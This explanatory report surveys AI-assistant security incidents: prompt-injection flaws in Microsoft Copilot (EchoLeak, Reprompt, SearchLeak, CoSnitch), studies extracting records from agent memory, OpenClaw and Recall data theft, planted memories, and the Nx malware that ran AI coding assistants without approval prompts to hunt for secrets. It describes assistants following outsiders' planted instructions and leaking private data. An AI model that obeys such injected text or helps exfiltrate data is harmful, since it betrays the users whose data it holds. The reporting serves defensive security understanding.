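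During the 2026 war, a poultry farmer in northern Israel opened the app for the webcam outside his chicken coop and found that its language had changed to Arabic. He might never have noticed the hack otherwise. The cyber directorate discovered that hackers had taken control of the camera, apparently because it had a view of Israeli forces moving along the Lebanese border. Michaels and colleagues report that the directorate helped him secure the camera and turn it so that it still showed his chickens but not the troops.

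The Dutch services also advise buyers to be alert to equipment from countries with hostile hacking programmes, such as China, Russia and Iran, and the Lithuanian agencies tell buyers not to buy cameras made in those three countries. Following this advice reduces the risk that a maker will help its own government to spy, but it does less to stop an outsider who guesses a password.

A traffic camera has to watch traffic, so its operator cannot point it elsewhere. The operator can keep it on a private network, but that may not be enough against a determined state. Brown suspects that Tehran's cameras were on such a network, and told Scientific American that cameras on private networks often require no password because their designers assume that no intruder will reach them.

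## Microsoft 365 Copilot: private files retrieved for an outsider

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's own mail and files. Only people with an account at the organisation can use it, but it reads their email, which can come from anyone. In 2025 and 2026, researchers demonstrated four flaws that would have let an outsider get private data out of Microsoft's Copilot products. Microsoft fixed all four, and there are no known victims.

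### How Copilot answers an office question

Suppose Maria, a buyer at a company that makes pumps, asks Copilot what delivery date her company agreed with Norvik, its supplier of motors. The language model behind Copilot has never seen the company's mail, so Copilot uses retrieval to find the answer:

1. Copilot searches the material that Maria can open. According to the security researcher Itay Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, this includes her mailbox, her OneDrive storage, the company's internal SharePoint sites and her Teams chats.
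2. It ranks what it finds by how well each item matches the question. Many systems do this by converting the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Microsoft has not published Copilot's exact method.
3. It copies extracts from the best matches and places them before the model with Maria's question. They might be an email from Norvik's sales manager, a colleague's Teams message and a page of the draft contract.
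4. The model reads everything together and replies that Norvik promised 14 March.

The third step can be written as a sum:

*what the model reads = Copilot's standing instructions + retrieved extracts + the user's question*

An outsider wrote one of those extracts. Copilot could not answer Maria's question without the sales manager's email, so Microsoft cannot simply exclude outside mail from the search.

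A stranger's email enters the same pool. If it mentions Norvik and delivery dates, the search may rank it highly, and Copilot will then give it to the model along with the draft contract. If the email contains a prompt injection, the model may follow the stranger's instructions while the contract is in its context.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, showed that this could happen in the real product through a flaw it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

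Aim Labs called EchoLeak a "zero-click" flaw because the victim did not have to click a link or open the email. The email did nothing until the victim asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. Aim Labs found that Copilot could retrieve the same email for questions on various topics, so the attacker did not need to guess a particular question.

According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in the model's context: the conversation so far, the extracts Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded at the start, such as the names of the user and the organisation. That is much less than the whole mailbox. If Maria had asked only about Norvik, the attacker might have got the contract but probably not the company's salaries. A long conversation on several subjects would have exposed more.

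The attacker also didn't need to know which secrets Maria's company had, because the model could pick out the most sensitive item in its context. An intruder who steals a million files has to search them afterwards, but with EchoLeak the victim's own assistant would have done the searching.

*EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral from George Washington University, calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It was a demonstration by researchers on a real product. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers had been affected, but does not explain how Microsoft determined this. An assessment by the US agency CISA, included in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no exploitation, but CISA recorded it just three days after the flaw became public.

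The lack of customer complaints is weak evidence that no misuse occurred, because Aim Labs could also make Copilot leave the malicious email out of the sources it cited. Because Microsoft runs the service, it was much better placed than its customers to look for misuse.

Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, company administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack before the repair.

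### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. EchoLeak used all three. Copilot retrieved private files, the stranger's email was the untrusted content, and data could leave when Copilot's answer was displayed. A browser displaying an answer may automatically contact other servers, for example to load a picture, and that request can carry data.

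Microsoft had filters to catch prompt injections on the way in and to stop data on the way out. Aim Labs got past both.

A filter that works most of the time gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent. An attacker can send 100 different emails at almost no cost, and would then have a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

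Removing any one of the three capabilities would stop the theft, but it would also make Copilot less useful. Copilot needs private data to answer questions about the company, and outside text to tell Maria what Norvik promised. Blocking outside communication seems least disruptive, but people want answers with links and pictures, and assistants increasingly send messages for their users. Some newer designs instead keep private data and untrusted text apart.

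Ravia and Willison disagree about whether EchoLeak was something new. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent, and argues that a precise name helps engineers build precise defences. He compares it with the stack overflow, a specific type of memory error for which programmers developed a specific safeguard. (Aim Security also developed a commercial product to detect scope violations.)

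In his post, also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), Willison replies that the pattern is old and had already appeared in a dozen products. He attributes it to the weakness behind all prompt injection, which is a model's inability to distinguish text by its source. The later Copilot flaws support his explanation, because they used different entry points from EchoLeak but also depended on Copilot following an outsider's instructions.

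### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

In 2026, the data security company Varonis published three more Copilot flaws. In all three, the attacker's instructions reached Copilot when the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, so the attacker did not have to wait for Copilot to retrieve an email.

| Flaw | Product | What the victim had to do | What an outsider could reach | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
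| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | Whatever the model had before it | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Click one link | Personal details, recent files, past conversations | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click one link | Mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | By 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Click one link | Connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive | August 2026 |

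Reprompt affected the consumer version of Copilot, not Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), an attacker could ask where the user lived, what holidays they had planned and which files they had opened that day. Copilot kept sending data even after the user closed the chat, and the attacker could base each new question on the previous answers. A burglar could have asked when a house would be empty instead of working out a pattern of life from weeks of observations. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Varonis told Microsoft about Reprompt in August 2025.

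SearchLeak affected the version of Microsoft 365 Copilot for organisations. It is a separate flaw from EchoLeak, though some reports confuse the two, and is listed as CVE-2026-42824. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) says the flaw could expose emails, meeting details and any company files that the victim could open. The paper's detailed example extracts only the subject line of one email, but services often put login codes there. An attacker who read a code within a few minutes might be able to get into another of the victim's accounts.

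Microsoft says in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) that it has fully fixed SearchLeak, that customers need to do nothing and that it knows of no exploitation. It rates the flaw "critical" but scores it 6.5, against 9.3 for EchoLeak. SearchLeak scores lower partly because it requires the victim to click. Without that requirement, the same flaw would score 7.5 under the standard formula.

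Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on the services that people connect to Copilot Personal. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a readable password. The account's owner had given Copilot permission to read the mail, so Google's mail service had not failed. United Nations University gives the flaw's severity as 8.8. Varonis has seen no evidence that attackers used it.

CoSnitch also included a way to write to Copilot's memory. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, the page could leave an instruction there that would affect later conversations. In one demonstration, Varonis made Copilot remember that a known security flaw posed no risk. To remove the instruction, the user would have had to find it in the memory settings and delete it, because changing the password would not have removed it.

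Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak, five for Reprompt and eight for CoSnitch, which Varonis reported in December 2025. Aim Labs and Varonis waited for Microsoft's repairs before publishing, so Copilot's customers were not exposed to a publicly known flaw, whereas Shark owners were for a week.

Researchers continue to find flaws of this type. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* notice describes another from 2026, CVE-2026-26129, which also required no action from customers. Willison's blog has 30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" about many companies' products.

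### Why file permissions do not stop this

Suppose that only Maria and two colleagues can open the Norvik contract. SharePoint blocks a stranger who tries to open it, but gives Copilot access when Copilot is working for Maria, because Maria is allowed to read the file. SharePoint checks whose account is making the request, but that check can't show whether Maria typed the instruction behind it or a stranger planted it.

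Varonis writes that Copilot "operates with the user's full graph permissions". Copilot reaches mail, files and calendars through Microsoft Graph, so the attacker benefits from the victim's access without logging in.

DJI and SharkNinja could fix their servers by adding a missing authorisation check. The Copilot cases involve no missing check, because the account is Maria's and she is allowed to open the file. Copilot is acting as what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them.

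To prevent this attack, a system would have to track where each instruction came from. Ravia argues that an email from outside should not be able to make the model use data from inside. Ordinary file permissions cannot express that rule, because they set who can open which files and do not cover the text that led to a request.

Permissions still limit what an attacker can reach. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees has accidentally shared a salary file with everyone. Most of them would never find it by browsing, but Copilot can find it in seconds, so an attacker could get it through any of the 2,000. If the company restricts the file to five people in payroll, the attacker has to trick one of those five. The Next Web recommends tightening access so that Copilot indexes less.

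### Extracting records from a shared memory

The Copilot demonstrations showed that attackers could extract data, but did not measure how much they would typically obtain. Laboratory experiments have tried to measure this. The earliest targeted retrieval databases. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues showed that carefully worded messages could make a system reveal private documents it had retrieved, and Jiang and colleagues then automated the attack.

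*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) applied the idea to agent memory, using two research prototypes. One helped clinicians query health records, and the other shopped on a simulated website. Each stored 200 earlier requests with its solutions to them. For every new request, the health agent retrieved the four most similar old ones to use as examples, and the shopping agent retrieved the top three.

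The researchers acted as a user who knew roughly what each agent was for but nothing about how it worked. With 30 messages, they recovered 50 of the 200 stored requests from the health agent and 26 of the 200 from the shopping agent.

The models revealed nearly every record they retrieved. The 30 messages to the health agent caused it to retrieve 55 different records, and it revealed 50 of them. The shopping agent revealed 26 of 27. The attack was limited mainly by retrieval, which kept returning the same records. Each message to the health agent retrieved four records, but more than half of the 120 retrievals were repeats.

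The share recovered also depends heavily on the size of the memory. The researchers repeated the test with different sizes, again using 30 messages:

| Records in memory | Recovered from the health agent | Recovered from the shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 (62%) | 18 (36%) |
| 100 | 43 (43%) | 24 (24%) |
| 200 | 50 (25%) | 26 (13%) |
| 500 | 59 (12%) | 34 (7%) |

When the memory was ten times larger, the attack extracted roughly twice as many records, but a much smaller share of the total. A figure such as "25% of records" therefore means little without the size of the memory and the number of attempts.

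Design choices unrelated to security can reduce the leak. The health agent originally compared requests by spelling, counting the character changes needed to turn one into another. When it compared meanings instead, the number of records recovered from a memory of 200 fell from 50 to 20. Retrieving fewer records each time also helped. But an attacker who worked out the ranking method could make the agent retrieve more. With 50 messages, this knowledge raised the number of different records the shopping agent retrieved from 35 to 84, although many of the extra records did not reach the attacker.

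Unlike Microsoft 365 Copilot, these prototypes had one memory shared by all users, so the attacker was an ordinary user reading other people's requests. According to the study, separate memories would limit the attack. Its figures therefore can't predict what EchoLeak would have taken from Maria. They are more relevant to a hospital department that gives all its clinicians one assistant and lets it learn from everyone's questions.

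### What commercial assistants remember

For *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Jarin, Le and Markopoulou tested five products in June and July 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They used free accounts, so their Copilot results concern the consumer product. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal details, and mentioned these details in ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember them. The details were unusual enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them.

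They then deleted the conversations but left the assistants' memories in place. ChatGPT still had 81% of the details, Copilot 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%. In a second version of the test, they pasted in documents containing phrases that sounded like requests to remember something. Copilot's share rose to 65%, even though the user had only asked for help with the document.

Users could not see everything the assistants had stored. In the first version of the test, Copilot and Gemini listed no memories, but both gave details when the researchers asked about each detail separately. A user who checks the memory page may therefore underestimate what an intruder could extract from the account.

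Deletion was also unreliable. The researchers deleted both conversations and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. After the first version of the test, ChatGPT revealed the correct detail in 27% of its answers to direct questions and Copilot in 24%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and 0% for Gemini. Copilot's rate after the second version was only 2%, but the difference is hard to explain because the test used only two invented people. As with Ecovacs' recordings, data may be kept longer than the user believes.

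Jarin and colleagues also tested whether remembered details could reach an outsider. They used only Gemini, because the other assistants did not send emails on their own. They counted a detail as leaked if it arrived in an email but had not come up in the conversation that led to that email. Gemini leaked the requested detail in 31.9% of cases, and leaked 59 of the 83 details (71%) at least once. These figures are consistent, since three independent attempts with a 31.9% chance each would reveal 68% of the details. The higher figure matters more for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

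This experiment is closer to a real theft than the one with shared memories because it used a commercial product with its normal memory. But the researchers entered the requests into Gemini themselves and assumed that an attacker could deliver them through a malicious email or web page. They therefore tested two parts of Willison's trifecta, access to private data and a way to send it out, but not exposure to untrusted text. EchoLeak and CoSnitch are evidence that the researchers' assumption is reasonable for Copilot, but not that the same attack would work on Gemini.

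Gemini was better at protecting official identifiers, leaking only 10% of them. But it disclosed a home address, an immigration status, a history of heavy drinking and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Software can't filter out a sentence about a miscarriage by its format, as it can with a card number.

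## OpenClaw and Microsoft Recall: memory kept on the user's computer

OpenClaw, a personal agent, and Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots, store what they remember on the user's computer. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot store it on their makers' servers. Local storage leaves no central collection of memories for an intruder to steal, but malware on the computer can reach the memories stored there. In February 2026, an infostealer copied one OpenClaw user's files. Researchers have demonstrated thefts from two versions of Recall, but there are no confirmed victims.

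### An agent that remembers in plain files

OpenClaw is open-source software, so anyone can read and change its code. It launched in November 2025 as ClawdBot and was briefly called Moltbot, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026). It runs on a personal computer, where it can connect to chat apps such as WhatsApp, read and write files, manage a calendar and search the web.

The language model behind an agent retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw saves notes and gives them to the model in later sessions. According to OpenClaw's documentation, these notes are ordinary text files. USER.md covers the owner's preferences, relationships and current projects, while MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions. Each day's detailed notes go into a dated file, and a background process called "dreaming" copies the useful parts into MEMORY.md. The soul.md file describes how the agent should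 behave.

Owners can open these files in any text editor to check and correct what the agent remembers. The memory pages of Copilot and Gemini did not fully allow this.

OpenClaw's developers warn in *Secrets, storage, and logs* that any program with access to the disk can read the transcripts of past sessions, which may include passwords and private messages. They advise owners to "treat disk access as the trust boundary", which means keeping malware off the computer, because OpenClaw does not protect its memory from malware that gets on. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also found that OpenClaw stored login tokens and keys without encryption.

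OpenClaw can import memory files from the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code, which also keep them as text on the disk. It leaves the originals in place, so some owners will have more than one copy of these files.

### The theft of February 2026

Hudson Rock, which reported the theft, had a commercial interest in the case because it sells services against infostealers and offers a free exposure check on its website. It also had an interest in seeing its own forecast confirmed. Paubox notes that Hudson Rock had been predicting such thefts since late January, and dates the infection to 13 February 2026.

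According to The Hacker News (2026), Hudson Rock's technology chief thought the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, a general-purpose infostealer, and that it had no component made for OpenClaw. It chose which files to copy by file type and folder name. Hudson Rock suggests that it was looking for ordinary passwords and keys and took the agent's files by accident. But the company also gives OpenClaw's folder as an example of the folder names the malware looked for. If someone had included that name in the malware's search list, the theft was less accidental than Hudson Rock suggests.

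Hudson Rock published images of three stolen files:

- The main settings file contained the victim's email address, the location of the agent's workspace and a token, which is a secret that lets a program connect to the agent.
- A second file contained the private key that the computer used to prove its identity to other parts of OpenClaw.
- The third was soul.md, which told the agent to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading, organising and learning.

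An attacker could use the token to connect remotely only if the victim's agent was reachable from the internet, and Hudson Rock does not say whether it was. The company says the private key could "potentially" get an attacker past checks on trusted devices and into encrypted logs or connected cloud services, but it does not report that anyone tried.

The malware also took memory files. Hudson Rock did not publish their contents, but wrote that they "likely contain" daily logs of the victim's activities, private messages and upcoming calendar events. It inferred this from soul.md, which told the agent to read and organise boldly, and assumed that such an agent would have written a lot down. The instruction does not show what this agent had read, or whether the victim had connected a calendar. OpenClaw was only about three months old, so the notes could not go back further than that.

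The two memory files that Hudson Rock names, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, may not have held a full record. OpenClaw's current documentation describes MEMORY.md as a short summary and "not a raw transcript, daily log, or exhaustive archive". The malware may also have taken the daily notes, but Hudson Rock does not name them.

Hudson Rock had images of the other files, so it could presumably have opened the memory files too. It may have kept their contents private to protect the victim. Its published evidence shows that the thief got the files but not how much they revealed.

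Some press coverage omitted this distinction. Techzine reported as fact that the files contained activity logs, private messages and calendar items, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* kept the word "likely".

### What a memory is worth to a thief

Memory files can reveal a victim's medical history or where their children go to school, which the victim cannot reset within minutes like a stolen password. The files can also describe people who never installed the agent, such as clients and relatives.

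An agent's memory gives a thief context that a password list lacks. A password list might show that somebody has an account with a particular bank. The agent's notes might also show that they are buying a house, their solicitor is Mr Hale and the deposit is due on 12 June. A fraudster who knew this could send a convincing false invoice on 11 June.

Passwords and keys are still worth more to many criminals, who can sell or use them in bulk without knowing anything about the victims. Somebody has to read a memory file to profit from it, although a language model can now do most of that reading for little money. A memory file is therefore worth more than a password list mainly to someone interested in a particular victim, such as a spy, a stalker or a fraudster planning a large theft. Nobody has reported what the February thief did with the files.

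An infostealer often copies what it finds and then stops, so nearly everything it gets is stored history, however long the intrusion goes unnoticed. If an agent keeps 180 days of notes, malware that runs for a few minutes can take about 180 days of them. If the owner deletes notes after 30 days, the thief gets 83% less. OpenClaw's developers recommend deleting old transcripts that the owner no longer needs, but facts that dreaming has already copied into MEMORY.md would remain.

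### Later thefts of keys and sessions

Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would build infostealer components specifically for agents' files. Criminals have since begun to target AI assistants, but the later public reports concern keys and logins, not memories.

*Anthropic Warning* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in August 2026 that infostealers were taking logged-in Claude sessions from people's browsers. A session keeps a user logged in between visits, so a thief who copies it does not need the password. The thieves spent the victims' paid allowances. They could presumably also have read the victims' past conversations, since a logged-in user can.

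*New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes a closer match to Hudson Rock's prediction. The security company Symantec found that an infostealer called Aoki, which originally targeted browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets, had begun taking keys and session files from AI assistants, including Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, Gemini, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Symantec compares a stolen AI key to a stolen payment card, because the thief can sell it or run up usage on it. A key may also give access to the victim's code and cloud services. The files Symantec listed do not include any assistant's memory.

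Attackers have also gotten in through OpenClaw's add-ons. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* that some were malicious, including two infostealers for Macs. In September, attackers tampered with a legitimate add-on that manages OpenClaw's memory, according to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). The altered version could run whenever the agent looked something up in its memory, but it stole passwords and keys rather than the contents of that memory.

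### Recall's first design

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new line of Windows computers with chips for running AI. The company described it as a "photographic memory" in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall took frequent snapshots of the screen so users could search for anything they had seen. All processing happened on the computer, and Microsoft received none of the snapshots.

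The security researcher Kevin Beaumont examined Recall before its release (summarised in Willison, 2024). Recall extracted the text from each snapshot and saved it in a database, so malware could take a lot of valuable information from a single file. Beaumont tested this with an off-the-shelf infostealer. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer, but the Recall data had already been stolen by the time the software responded.

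A thief can send the extracted text much faster than the pictures. Suppose Recall takes a snapshot every five seconds during an eight-hour day, each picture is 200 kilobytes and each screen contains 2,000 characters. The day's 5,760 snapshots would produce about 1,150 megabytes of pictures and 11.5 megabytes of text. At an upload speed of 10 megabits per second, the pictures would take about 15 minutes to send and the text about nine seconds. The thief could also search the text for a name or the word "password" without looking at any pictures.

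Microsoft had told reporters that a hacker could not take Recall data remotely. Neowin's *Windows 11's new AI feature makes it way too easy to steal* quotes Beaumont's reply that he had already automated the process. He had also built a website that could search a stolen Recall database, but he withheld it to give Microsoft time to improve the design. It's FOSS explains that Microsoft was relying on disk encryption and thought an attacker would need physical access to the computer.

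In June 2024, another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted the database. According to Voss, the underlying problem was that any program running under the user's account could read the database. Voss and iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* both date the tool to June 2024, before the redesign. GeekWire (2026) dates it to April 2025, which would mean that the released version of Recall had the same flaw.

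### The delay and the redesign

On 7 June 2024, Microsoft said Recall would be off by default, would require users to prove they were present, and would encrypt its search database. On 13 June, it postponed the general release planned for 18 June and said volunteers in its Windows Insider programme would test Recall first. They received it in November, and Microsoft released it to owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025.

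The table compares the original design with the one that Microsoft released.

| | Design of May 2024 | Version released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Extracted text | Readable by any program the user runs | Encrypted, along with the snapshots |
| Access | Logging in to Windows is enough | User also has to show their face or fingerprint, with a PIN as a fallback |
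| What it leaves out | Private browsing, and apps and websites the user excludes | The same, plus a filter for passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers |

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the main technical change, an enclave, which is an area of the computer's memory that the rest of Windows cannot read, even with administrator rights. Recall decrypts and searches its data inside the enclave, using keys that a security chip protects. When the user searches, Windows checks their face or fingerprint, the enclave releases only what they asked for, and access then times out.

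But the program that shows the results to the user runs outside the enclave. Microsoft acknowledged this in 2024, calling the program "untrusted in this architecture". It said that its own security team and an unnamed outside company had tested Recall.

Microsoft said only that the filter "helps reduce" how many passwords, ID numbers and card numbers Recall stores. In August 2025, The Register tested the released version and found that Recall still saved some card numbers and passwords. Even if the filter worked perfectly, the snapshots would still contain private conversations and medical letters.

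Snapshots can also undermine protections in other apps. The messaging app Signal lets people send messages that disappear after a set time, but a picture of the message would remain in Recall. According to Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*, Signal, the Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard have added features that stop Recall from capturing them. Without Signal's feature, the sender of a message would have to trust the recipient's Recall settings.

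Some organisations chose not to rely on the redesign. GeekWire reports that in April 2025 the University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned of "substantial and unacceptable" security, legal and privacy problems with Recall and strongly urged the university's administrators to disable it.

### The 2026 test and Microsoft's reply

In 2026, Hagenah published a test of the released version of Recall. He targeted the program that displays the results, which receives decrypted snapshots and text. Other programs running under the same account can interfere with it. His tool waited until the user unlocked Recall and then copied the data as it came out. It did not need administrator rights or break the encryption, and iTnews reports that he called the enclave "rock solid".

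Malware would not necessarily have to wait, because it could make Recall show a genuine Windows security prompt that the user might approve out of habit, according to Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026). According to daily.dev, Beaumont confirmed Hagenah's findings and noted that the database also recorded types of user activity that Microsoft had not disclosed.

Windows Central reports that Hagenah's tool could take the most recent snapshots and some information about the database without the user unlocking it by face or fingerprint. The tool could also delete the whole database, which might destroy evidence that investigators would need after a break-in.

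Hagenah reported his findings to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. On 3 April, Microsoft closed the case as "not a vulnerability". Its spokesman said that the access Hagenah had demonstrated was consistent with the intended protections and did "not represent a bypass of a security boundary". He added that the time limit on access reduced the impact of malicious requests. But Windows Central reports that the tool could keep accessing data long after the user stopped using Recall.

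Microsoft's position makes sense given that Windows deliberately allows programs running under the same account to interact, which antivirus software depends on. But Tech Brew points out that such interactions usually expose a single password or file, not a running record of everything the user does.

In 2024, Microsoft wrote that Recall's time limit "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with a user's login. According to PC Gamer, Hagenah says his tool creates "precisely the scenario Microsoft's architecture is supposed to restrict". Microsoft can reply that restricting an attack does not mean preventing it. That defense is weaker for the snapshots he extracted without unlocking Recall, because Microsoft had written that snapshots "are available only after you authenticate".

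There is little evidence that criminals have used any of these methods. GeekWire writes that malicious hackers already have code for stealing Recall's snapshots, but supports this only with a technical article by Beaumont. It also reports that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers can run Recall, so most infostealer victims would have no snapshots to steal.

### What encryption can and cannot stop

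Encryption at rest scrambles data stored on a disk so that only someone with the key can read it. It works well against a thief who steals a switched-off computer. But when the owner logs in, Windows or macOS unlocks the disk for all the owner's programs, so malware running under the owner's account can read whatever the owner can.

Disk encryption would therefore not have protected the OpenClaw user's files in February. Recall's released version adds a separate lock that stays closed after the user logs in. The table compares the protection against a thief and against malware running as the user.

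| Situation | OpenClaw | Recall, 2024 design | Recall, released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the computer while it is off | Protected if the disk is encrypted | Protected by disk encryption | Protected |
| Malware runs while the user is logged in but has not unlocked the memory | Readable, as there is no separate lock | Readable, as there is no separate lock | Mostly protected, though Hagenah took recent snapshots |
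| Malware runs after the user unlocks the memory | Readable | Readable | Hagenah could copy what Recall released |

The redesign's separate lock is most useful against malware that runs briefly. If somebody opens Recall once in a 40-hour working week and an infostealer runs for one random hour of that week, it has about a 1 in 40 chance of running when the user unlocks Recall. Malware that runs all week is certain to be running at that moment, and malware that triggers the security prompt could succeed much sooner.

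OpenClaw could not easily copy Recall's design. Recall needs to open its memory only when a person searches it, so it can require a fingerprint. An agent has to read its memory whenever it works, including while its owner is asleep. If it needed a fingerprint each time, it could not work alone, and if the memory stayed unlocked overnight, malware could read it too.

OpenClaw's developers suggest running the agent under a separate user account or on a separate computer. An infostealer that the owner installs while browsing would then not automatically be able to read the agent's files. This separation does not help if the malware arrives in one of the agent's own add-ons. It is also less convenient, because the owner has to give the agent access to each file it needs.

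In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Computer History, a product similar to Recall that records what a user does on a Mac so that ChatGPT can refer to it. WinFuture's *ChatGPT macht auf Windows Recall* (2026) reports that it stores this record on the computer without encryption, much as Recall's first design stored its text. Microsoft has been testing a Windows app called Project Pantheon. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) reports that the app saves only what the user selects instead of automatically recording the screen. Malware could still steal the saved items, but there would be far fewer of them.

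### Planted memories

An attacker can also add to an agent's memory. In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text from an untrusted source could plant a note in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The note made ChatGPT send him the user's later conversations. A planted note can therefore let an attacker follow new conversations as they happen, while a stolen copy of the memory covers only the period before the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw that let the data out, but untrusted text could still add notes to the memory.

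Researchers have since planted notes in other assistants, including Copilot in the CoSnitch attack. ClawBeat's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (2026) describes research on OpenClaw by the security company IronCore Labs. OpenClaw recognised and blocked the researchers' direct prompt injections, but it also recorded what had happened in its daily notes, sometimes in the attacker's own words. In later sessions, it treated those notes as its own and could act on the instructions it had blocked.

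OpenClaw's documentation describes a safeguard that keeps material from untrusted sources out of MEMORY.md, the agent's long-term memory, during dreaming. But when the owner starts a new session, the agent also loads the notes from today and yesterday, possibly before dreaming has processed them. A planted instruction might therefore affect the agent for up to two days without ever reaching MEMORY.md.

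As with CoSnitch, a planted note stays until the owner finds and deletes it, even if they have deleted the email or web page it came from. The search is easier in OpenClaw because the owner can read all of its plain files, but an instruction worded like an ordinary reminder would be easy to miss.

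## Nx, Gemini and Binance: the victim's own AI tools

The infostealer that hit an OpenClaw user in February 2026 only copied files. Other intruders have instructed their victims' AI tools. In August 2025, malware in tampered versions of Nx, a popular programming tool, prompted AI assistants on developers' computers to look for files worth stealing. The same year, researchers showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant act against its user. In October 2026, thieves used an internal AI tool at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, as part of a theft of about $6.3 billion. Very little is public about what the tool did.

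### Four hours of tampered software

Nx helps programmers build and test large projects. Developers install it about six million times a week from npm, a public registry of ready-made code. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, that somebody stole the key Nx used to publish on npm and uploaded altered versions on 26 August 2025. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, npm removed the last of them 4 hours and 12 minutes after the first appeared.

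The attackers got the key through a flaw in the automated checks on Nx's code. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had posted about the flaw on 21 August, about six hours after Nx introduced it. Nx tried to undo the change the next day, but a vulnerable copy remained accessible, and the attackers used it on 24 August.

The malware ran as soon as a developer installed one of the altered versions. Ordinary code in it collected login tokens and other secrets. It also looked for three AI coding assistants, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to list files that might be valuable, running them in modes that skip the usual requests for the user's approval. It then uploaded what it had gathered to a public page in the victim's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The attackers therefore needed no server of their own, but anyone else who found the page could copy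 the secrets too.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets published this way. Others may have run the malware without losing anything, because it uploaded files only if the victim's computer had GitHub's command-line tool.

The attackers then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private code repositories public. These belonged to at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of them run by organisations. A few days later, the attackers used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 more repositories from a single organisation. Some of the code contained more passwords and keys, and Wiz found thousands that still worked.

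GitHub took the public pages down quickly, but it was slower to cancel the tokens. More than 24 hours after the removal, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. After GitHub cancelled them in bulk, about 5% still worked. Wiz, a cloud security company, contacted more than 50 affected organisations, and most had not known about the theft.

### How often the assistants complied

Wiz collected leaked data from more than 1,000 victims, so it could check what the assistants had contributed. An assistant could help the attackers only if several conditions were met, and each one often wasn't.

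| What the attackers needed | What Wiz found |
|---|---|
| An assistant on the computer | About half of the victims had at least one. Claude was the most common, while about 15% had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q |
| An assistant that was ready to work | Some had run out of credit, had login problems or still wanted the user's approval |
| An assistant that agreed | Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often |
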